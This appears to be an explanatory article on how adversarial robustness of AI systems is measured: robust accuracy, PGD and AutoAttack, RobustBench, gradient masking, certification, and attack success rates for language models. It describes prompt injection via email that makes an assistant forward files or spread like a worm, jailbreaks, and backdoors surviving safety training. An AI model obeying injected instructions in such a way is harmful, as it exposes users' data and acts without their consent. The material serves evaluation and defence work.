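# What adversarial robustness scores show, and do not show, about the security of AI systems

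## What is being secured, and what does a robustness test examine?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps working correctly while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. For image classifiers, the score that researchers and developers usually report is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every small change the test allows. For chatbots and other products built on language models, the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed under the rules of the test. How much either score shows about a system's security depends on what security means for that system and which attacks the testers tried.

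### Security, accuracy, reliability and safety

US law defines information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats this definition across its security guidance and lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the properties to preserve. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), briefly defines each one. Confidentiality means only authorised people see the information. Integrity means nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means people can reach and use it when they need to.

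The word "unauthorised" in the definition implies an adversary, which is how security differs from accuracy. Accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody chose to make the system fail. Suppose a spam filter lets through one malicious message in a thousand. That error rate may be acceptable for ordinary mail, but a spammer who discovers which message gets through can send it to everybody, and the same filter will then fail every time.

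In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can estimate how often chance problems such as dropped connections and blurred scans will occur, but an attacker's next move has no such frequency because the attacker chooses it. Safety concerns harm to life, health or property, whatever the cause. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has a safety problem even though there is no attacker, while a rival who secretly reads a firm's contracts breaches its security without endangering anyone. The framework also uses "robustness" broadly, to describe systems that limit harm to people in unexpected settings, however those settings arise. Adversarial robustness covers the settings that somebody creates on purpose.

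### An email assistant, and where an attacker could act

For example, an office worker might use an email assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the worker's files and can send mail in the worker's name. The firm that sells the assistant rents the language model from another company, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever the user types) and connects the model to mail and file tools.

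The obvious assets are the messages and files. The authority to send mail as the worker is also an asset, because colleagues and banks will act on emails from that address. Other assets include the contact list, the system prompt, the model's parameters (which the model company wants to keep secret), any personal records in the training data, and the assistant's availability.

An attacker could act at many points, some of them long before the worker signs up:

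- In the training data. Developers scrape text from across the web, and an attacker who controls a few of the sites controls a little of the data.
- In the model itself, if a supplier or someone inside the supply chain has tampered with it.
- In the software libraries, plug-ins, servers and accounts on which the product runs.
- In the conversation, where a user (or somebody with the user's password) types directly to the model.
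- In the messages and files. Anyone who knows the worker's address can put text in front of the model.
- At the tools and their permissions. An assistant that may send mail anywhere without asking is worth more to an attacker than one that must wait for the worker's approval.

The messages and files an AI assistant reads expose it to a weakness that has no exact counterpart in a conventional mail program. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as one run of text, so a sentence in an incoming email can work as an order to the assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that someone has typed into a form field.

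Most of these points lie outside the model. The model turns text into text; the deployed system also includes the software, data, permissions, people and procedures around it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what a Microsoft team learned from attacking the company's own machine-learning systems, which had millions of users. The team had full access to the systems' workings. The flaws were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have removed them. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input and the models downstream processed it. The rest of the system could also help the defender. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the team suggested that systems stop responding after several bad inputs. This is one company's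 experience and it predates today's assistants, but it gives a reason to expect that a system may be either weaker or stronger than its model's score indicates.

### The parts of a threat model

Nobody can defend the email assistant against every attack, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. A threat model has five parts.

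The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. One attacker wants the contract files, another wants to send invoices in the worker's name, and a third only wants to make the assistant useless for a day.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also classify adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence being tested, as white-box attacks.

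Access means the parts of the system the attacker can reach, such as the training data, the model, the chat window, or the inbox. The allowed actions are what the attacker may do there. For instance, an attacker may be able to add examples to a training set but not choose their labels, or send messages to the inbox but not change the system prompt. In image tests, the allowed action is typically to change the pixels by up to a fixed amount.

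An attacker's resources are time, money, skill, computing power and number of tries. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the term "work factor", meaning the effort an attack requires, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles of computer security. Perfect security is usually unattainable, so the defender aims to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. In their example, an attacker who can upload a file to a vision system only has to swap the picture, but one who must get past a camera has to build or project a convincing object, which is much more expensive. The number of tries matters for the same reason. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is practical if queries are free but not if the system locks the account after ten.

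A robustness test fixes all five parts, whether or not its designers write them down. Its score is a result about that attacker.

### The classes of attack

The closest thing the field has to a common list is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST publishes as AI 100-2 (current edition March 2025). It separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The email assistant is generative, and the spam filter in front of it is predictive. The taxonomy then sorts attacks by whether their goal is to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality). For generative systems it adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

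In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the model is in use so that the model makes a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A fraudster, for instance, might retouch the picture in a phishing message until the spam filter lets it through.

Poisoning happens earlier, in training. The attacker tampers with the data or the model, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered. Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier, so that later malicious mail would get through. They consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases they describe all involved systems that kept learning from new input. They are less reassuring about generative models, citing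 experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by a customer and additional safety training.

Privacy attacks extract information. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this reveals that the person has the disease. Other attacks recover the training text itself, or the system prompt. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to copy its function or parameters. This is often a step towards another attack, since the attacker can use the copy to prepare white-box attacks on the original.

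In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who places instructions in material the model reads, and the user is often the victim. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection; in the direct kind, the user types the instructions.) Vassilev and colleagues use an email client in several of their examples, which together threaten every property on the list. An injected message could make the model forward private mail to the attacker, or send copies of the message to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads like a worm. Injected text can also give the model a long, pointless task that keeps it from answering.

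This list omits stolen passwords and unpatched servers because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave the rest to conventional cybersecurity. The division makes sense for a taxonomy, but an owner of the assistant has to worry about both kinds of threat. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience lists the general security of the underlying software and hardware among the risks that AI systems share with other software.

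### How two measures became the standard ones

Researchers were attacking spam filters with altered messages by 2004. The modern literature dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective general method. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each part of the input) to find the most damaging alteration. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image.

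Images suited this work well because pixel values vary continuously, so gradient methods apply directly, and because a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, lets a tester state exactly how much the attacker may alter an image. Two laboratories could run the same attack under the same limit and compare results. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues described a "standard" threat model in which most research called a network robust if it correctly classified a certain percentage of test inputs altered within a fixed distance. They linked the model's appeal to machine learning's use of common datasets and benchmarks to make progress, and they doubted that it matched the attackers deployed systems face.

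Text fits this scheme badly. Words are discrete, and two requests for the same forbidden thing can share almost no characters. An open-ended answer also has no single correct label to check it against. This is probably why testers of language models began counting successful attacks. They collect a set of goals, attack the model, and have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decide which attempts worked. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry, which the OECD has not vetted, that traces this measure, the attack success rate, to the earlier research on perturbations and applies it to both image classifiers and language models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls it a standard metric in the literature on red teaming, the practice of testing a system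 by attacking it as an adversary would.

### Which attacks the scores cover

The two scores cover a fairly small part of the NIST classes. The table shows what they usually cover, with an example from the email assistant for each class.

| Class of attack | Case | What is at stake | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A retouched image gets a phishing message past the spam filter | Integrity | Robust accuracy, for changes within a set size |
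| Poisoning and backdoors | Tampered training data plants a hidden behaviour | Mainly integrity | Neither |
| Membership inference and data extraction | Queries reveal a person's record in the training data | Confidentiality | Neither |
| Model extraction | Queries let a rival copy the model | Confidentiality | Neither |
| Jailbreak | The user gets the model to write a scam | Limits on misuse | Attack success rate |
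| Prompt injection | An incoming message makes the assistant forward files | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Attack success rate, if the test includes outside material |
| Conventional intrusion | A thief logs in with the worker's password | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Neither |

Robustness tests leave out backdoors and stolen records more from habit than necessity. A tester could compute a success rate for either, since a success rate is only a proportion. But most of the public benchmarks that Vassilev and colleagues list for generative models measure jailbreaks. AgentDojo is the one they single out for prompt injection. Its testers plant hostile instructions in the data that an agent's tools return and check whether the agent carries them out.

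The difference matters to anyone buying the email assistant. Suppose the seller quotes a low attack success rate on a jailbreak benchmark. The attacker in that test is the user, who tries to get text that the developer has forbidden. A stranger who emails the worker reaches the assistant through the inbox and wants the worker's files. Injection attacks can borrow techniques from jailbreaks, so the quoted rate is some evidence about the stranger's chances, but it is weak. To get better evidence, a tester would have to put hostile text in the inbox, leave the mail and file tools connected, and record what the assistant sends.

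## How is robustness to small input changes measured?

Robust accuracy is the usual score for a classifier such as the email assistant's spam filter. Researchers measure it mostly on two public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1.

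### Robust accuracy and minimum distance

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no allowed change makes the model give a wrong label. Formally, if an image x has correct label y and Δ is the set of allowed changes, a change δ in Δ succeeds when the model gives x + δ any label other than y. This standard is strict because an image counts as a failure if even one of the huge number of changes in Δ succeeds. An image that the model mislabels without any change also counts as a failure.

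Usually Δ contains every change whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squares). The standard budget for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is 8/255. Image files record brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every number by up to eight steps. Testers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same, but a real attacker can make larger changes.

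The same facts can be expressed as distances. Each image has a minimum adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err. If the model already gets the image wrong, the distance is zero. An image survives a test at budget ε if its minimum distance is greater than ε, so

ρ(ε) = the share of test images whose minimum distance is greater than ε.

Suppose a test has five images with minimum distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is 80%, which is the same as clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered images. It falls to 40% at ε = 0.03, because only two images need a larger change than that to be misclassified, and to zero at ε = 0.1. Robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because a larger ε includes every change that a smaller one allows. A published robust accuracy is the value at one chosen ε.

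### Converting robust accuracy to a success rate

Suppose a model classifies 90 of every 100 images correctly before an attack (90% clean accuracy) and 60 after it (60% robust accuracy). The attack succeeded on 30 of the 90 images that the model had classified correctly, or one third.

Some researchers would call the success rate 40%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts every image that the model misclassifies after the attack and divides by the number of images in the whole dataset. Ten of those 40 errors would have happened without the attack. The two conventions give similar results for a good classifier but can differ widely for a poor one.

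This may explain a surprising result from medical imaging. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) tested seven models from two families, convolutional networks and vision transformers, on four collections of medical images covering tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The researchers used seven attacks and five ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They designed each set of altered images on one model and tried it on every model in the same family, which gave 3,500 combinations. They correlated the attacks' success rate with the ℓ2 size of the change and with two measures of how closely the altered image resembled the original.

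The three distortion measures were strongly correlated with each other (at least 0.87 in absolute value), but none had a correlation stronger than 0.17 with the success rate in either family. Raising ε sixteenfold barely helped the attacker. Among convolutional networks, the success rate of changes designed on a different model stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and distortion measure different things and that testers should report both.

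The models may have been unable to classify the medical images even before the attack. They had learned from ImageNet's everyday photographs, and the researchers gave them no further training on medical images. The study also counts any wrong answer after the attack as a success, and it does not give the models' accuracy on unaltered images. A model that never learned to classify tissue slides will get most of them wrong at every ε, which would produce the same flat line. Success rates on only the images that each model first classified correctly would show whether this happened. For the transformers, the success rate also had almost no room to rise when the attacker had the target model itself, because it was at least 99.5% at every ε.

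Despite these doubts, an attack's success rate on an image classifier means little without the norm and ε, because an attack that makes invisible changes can have the same rate as one that makes obvious changes.

### How a search looks for the worst case

Nobody can try every change in Δ, so testers search for a bad one. The search minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to a wrong answer. One common choice is the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe a general procedure that most gradient-based attacks share:

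1. Start from the original image or from a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each number in the image so that the loss falls fastest.
3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds ε, or a pixel has left the 0–1 range, move the image back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and return the best image found along the way.

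This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and "projected" refers to the fourth step. PGD is a local search, so it may stop at an input change that works poorly and miss a much more effective one nearby.

PGD searches for an error within a fixed budget, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack can do this by tightening the budget after each success and loosening it after each failure. It returns a distance for every image, so a single run gives an estimate of the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

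### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The outcome of a search depends on the loss, the step size and the number of steps. A researcher testing their own new defence has little reason to tune these settings until the defence breaks. Pintor and colleagues mention two published defences that their designers tested with only seven and ten steps of PGD.

AutoAttack removes most of these choices by running four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that will cause an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. An ensemble is stronger than any one of its attacks because different attacks fail on different images.

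In an example in the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test a robust model from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly. After an ordinary PGD attack, 29 of the 50 are still correct, for a robust accuracy of 58%. AutoAttack's first component changes the answer on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct. The second changes one more, leaving 26, or 52%. The published figure for this model, from the full attack on the full test set, is 59.53%. It is higher because 50 images are a very small sample, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

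RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the dataset, the norm and the budget, which is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. If another attack has reduced a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

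The benchmark also generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but prefer reliable figures for some defences to inflated figures for all. A buyer whose spam filter adds random noise to each picture before classifying it will therefore find no comparable model on the leaderboard.

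The table shows some CIFAR-10 results from the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the software. The list's newest entries are from 2024, and the full leaderboard has a few more models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success on images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-placed model, ℓ∞ (2024) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
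| Model in the 50-image demonstration (2019) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% |
| Model with ordinary training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| First-placed model, ℓ2 (2023) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11.1% |

Ordinary training gives no protection at this budget, even though the ordinary model has better clean accuracy than the ℓ∞ leader. Scores have risen, but slowly. The best ℓ∞ figure in the leaderboard printed by Croce and colleagues was 66.56%, for a model from March 2021. The ℓ2 leader's higher score is not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ leader's, because the two budgets are not equivalent. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each moves by about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps, compared with eight under the ℓ∞ rule.

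### Why attacks give an upper bound

If an attack finds an altered image that fools the model, anyone can check the result by running the model on that image. If the attack finds no such image, none may exist, or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on the test images.

Exhaustive checking would measure robustness exactly, but Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp budgets this calculation is NP-hard even for very simple networks. This means that no known exact method stays practical as networks grow.

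The quality of the bound depends on details that readers of the score seldom see. Cinà and colleagues report tests of 102 attacks on nine networks using AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks. They score each attack by how close its curve comes to the best curve obtained by combining all the attacks. One of the strongest attacks, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts. A developer using the second library would have measured the same model as much more robust.

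A weak attack can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it, so some comparisons are safe even with a weak attack. Suppose a firm has tested its present model thoroughly and gives a new candidate a quick test with a weaker attack. If the candidate scores lower at every ε, the firm can reject it, because a stronger attack could only lower its score further. If the candidate scores higher, the firm can conclude very little until it runs the stronger attack.

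### Masked gradients and hardness inversion

Some defences make the search for adversarial examples fail without removing those examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as a local gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. This can happen in several ways, even if the designers did not intend it. A model that rounds its inputs has zero gradient almost everywhere, because rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel. A model that adds random noise has a different gradient each time it runs. A model with extremely confident outputs may produce gradients so small that the computer stores them as zero.

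One check is to plot the loss around an image. For the defence in that paper, the loss was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to make progress.

Readers can also check whether reported scores are logically consistent. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence scores better against a strictly stronger attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and can run the same attacks, so robust accuracy against the white-box attacker cannot truly be higher. If a paper reports that it is, the white-box search has failed. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists two similar checks, which are less strict because they compare attack methods rather than attackers: an attack with many steps should beat an attack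 with one step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not.

Testing at very large budgets can also show whether an evaluation is faulty. At ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image to the same mid-grey. The model must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. The designers had cited the drop in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients. The paper concludes that it was, because accuracy had not dropped far enough, and identifies a numerically unstable calculation in the code as the likely cause.

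Masked gradients can also distort estimates of the minimum distance that are made without running an attack. CLEVER, for example, uses sampled gradients to estimate how large a change must be to fool a model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that gradient masking misleads CLEVER just as it misleads an attack, and that CLEVER's result is not a true lower bound.

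### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of debugging into six automatic checks, one for each way they found that a gradient-based attack can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness or noise makes the gradient uninformative | The loss varies by 10% or more on average among 100 points very close to the image |
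| Implementation error | The software returns the last image it tried and discards an earlier success | The final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did |
| Non-converging attack | The steps are too few or the wrong size | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
| Non-adaptive attack | The search runs on a simplified copy that omits part of the defence | The altered image fools the copy but not the real model |
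| Unreachable misclassification | The search is stuck, for instance in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on ε |

The last check works for the same reason as the grey-image argument. With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, so a successful change must exist.

Pintor and colleagues found the implementation error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It is easy to fix, because the software only has to keep the best image found during the search. Using too few steps is also easy to correct, but adapting the search to an unusual defence takes expertise, and the researchers say it is hard to automate.

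They suggest checking for the two gradient problems on a small sample first, because either would make the full attack a waste of time. The tester then runs the attack, checks for the next three failures, fixes any that appear and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and the indicators detect no problem, the tester tries the unlimited attack. They applied the method to seven defences that others had evaluated wrongly. They also found that the robustness claims for six models from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable.

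Pintor and colleagues compare a model that withstands an attack to software that has passed its tests. Some known bugs are absent, but others may remain, and a different attack might still succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that existing attacks and their default settings were developed against older defences, so there is a good chance that any one of them will work poorly on a new defence. It recommends using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a randomised model of a kind that RobustBench would exclude kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

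### Measuring the whole curve

Even a good search at one ε gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed replacing tests at a single ε with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. They argue that a single point can mislead because models' curves cross. One model may be more robust at small ε and another at large ε, so the ranking depends on a value that somebody chose years ago.

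They began with seven attack methods, which they also ran with random restarts and with particular wrong classes as targets. They tested these on 30 published robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The norms were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes) and ℓ0 (the number of changed values). An algorithm then divided a fixed amount of computing among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improved the combined curve most per unit of computing. It produced ensembles of three sizes, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the model. The researchers built the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13 to check that the method worked on unfamiliar models.

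The largest ensemble came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 of those models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison of whole curves is slightly indirect because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and join the results with straight lines.

At the standard budgets, where the two can be compared directly, the results are more mixed. Under ℓ2, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and left robust accuracy an average of 1.5 percentage points lower. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points, and the ensemble matched or beat it on only five models. This is mildly reassuring about the ℓ∞ leaderboard, since a very different set of attacks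 produced nearly the same figures, though there may still be errors that both sets of attacks miss.

The rankings were less stable. As Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve, relative to the best results achieved by any model in the pool. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the score doesn't show at which values of ε a model is strong. A buyer who cares only about barely visible changes could be better served by the result at a single small ε.

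The "best known curve" is only the best that this pool of attacks found, so it is another upper bound. All the attacks in the pool are white-box and use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack's gradient-free component is most useful against these defences.

### Certified accuracy

Certification gives a lower bound on a model's true robustness. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call a model locally robust at an image if no change of size ε or less alters its answer. A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove this, and it is sound if it never approves an image where the model is not locally robust.

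A model can be locally robust on an image that it classifies incorrectly. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust on all of them at every ε, but it is correct on only one in ten CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves local robustness.

A complete certifier fails to certify an input only if an adversarial example exists, while an incomplete one may also fail because it could not find a proof. Complete certification is as computationally hard as calculating exact robust accuracy, so most methods for large networks are incomplete, and their certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If a model still classifies 60% of images correctly under attack and 45% are certified, its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. RobustBench reports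 only the upper figure because, according to Croce and colleagues, certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Accuracy under attack depends on which attacks existed at the time of the test, while a valid proof also covers attacks not yet invented. They admit that certified defences are not widely adopted.

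### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for large networks by changing the classifier. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. For a given image, it makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f outputs most often.

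Let p be the probability that f chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. Now suppose an attacker shifts the original image by a change of ℓ2 length r. The noisy copies of the shifted image form a cloud that overlaps heavily with the first cloud if r is small compared with σ, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, the winning class's share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class is certain to win as long as its share stays above one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, the share reaches that level when r/σ equals Φ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

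R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16. No change with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer for this image. If p were 0.9, the radius would be about 0.64. A larger σ raises the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies noisier and harder for f to classify, which tends to lower p.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If f chose the same class on 688 noisy copies out of 688, the tester could be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The certificate holds only with that confidence. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate these methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that version but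 deploys f by itself to save time has no guarantee.

A radius of 1.16 limits the ℓ2 length of the whole change to an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these values. If every value changes by the same amount a, the ℓ2 length is a × √150,528, or about 388a. The certificate therefore covers a uniform change of up to about 1.16/388 = 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

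For ImageNet, RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each number in the image by up to 4/255, or about 0.016. A change that uses the full budget on every number has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, more than five times the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate also covers changing a single number from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Certified accuracy at this ℓ2 radius is therefore not a lower bound on robust accuracy at 4/255 under ℓ∞. A certified lower bound and an attack-based upper bound enclose the true robust accuracy only if they use the same classifier, test images, norm and ε.

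## What does an attack success rate measure?

Each robust accuracy on RobustBench has a specified dataset, norm and ε, and every test image has one correct label. Attack success rates for language models have no such common rules. Two testers can run the same attacks on the same model and correctly report 20% and 60% because they counted different things.

### The parts of the rate

An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful under a stated protocol. When testers count goals, the formula for n goals is

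ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)/n,

where yᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the attacker reached goal i, and 0 otherwise. The protocol has five parts, and a change in any of them can change the rate:

- The goals. For the email assistant, one goal might be to get the contract files sent to an outside address.
- The conditions of attack. These cover what the attacker knows and can reach, and how the testers set up the target, including its system prompt, its safeguards and its temperature (the setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each word).
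- The attempt budget k, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal.
- The judge, whether a person, a rule or a model.
- The rule for combining many attempts into one number.

To see how much the rule for combining results matters, suppose testers try each of four attacks once on each of five goals. Attack A reaches goals 1 and 2, attack B reaches goal 1, attack C reaches goal 3, and attack D reaches none.

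| Combining rule | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | How often does a single attempt work? | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Best single attack | How many goals does the most successful attack reach? | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Any success | For how many goals does at least one attack work? | 3 of 5, or 60% |

Researchers have not settled on names for these rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that "Top-1" means any success in one large jailbreak study and the best single attack in another. Many of the papers it reviewed defined the rate ambiguously, and often the published code left out the calculation. It also calls "attack success rate" a misleading name, since jailbreak studies mostly count goals rather than attempts. Other studies do count attempts. For example, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues,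 2026) defines the rate as the share of attempts that the judge labels successful.

Testers also choose whether to score an attack on the goals they used to develop it or on new ones. An attack usually succeeds more often on the goals it was tuned for.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they are estimates of what will happen to other patients. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be meaningless, however many patients took part.

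A success rate is an estimate too. Claims that one jailbreak is better than another, or that one model is safer, are about goals and responses that nobody has tested. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model to define exactly what a rate estimates. The model has three components: the criteria for a successful attack, the distribution the goals are drawn from, and the conditions of attack. Together these determine a true rate, α, the probability that the attacker reaches a goal drawn from that distribution.

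They then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two true rates to be commensurable, so that the difference between them bears on the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each observed rate to be a sound measurement of its own true rate. Different attempt budgets violate the first condition, while badly chosen goals and faulty judges violate the second. A confidence interval fixes neither problem, because it only describes the variation from testing a limited sample.

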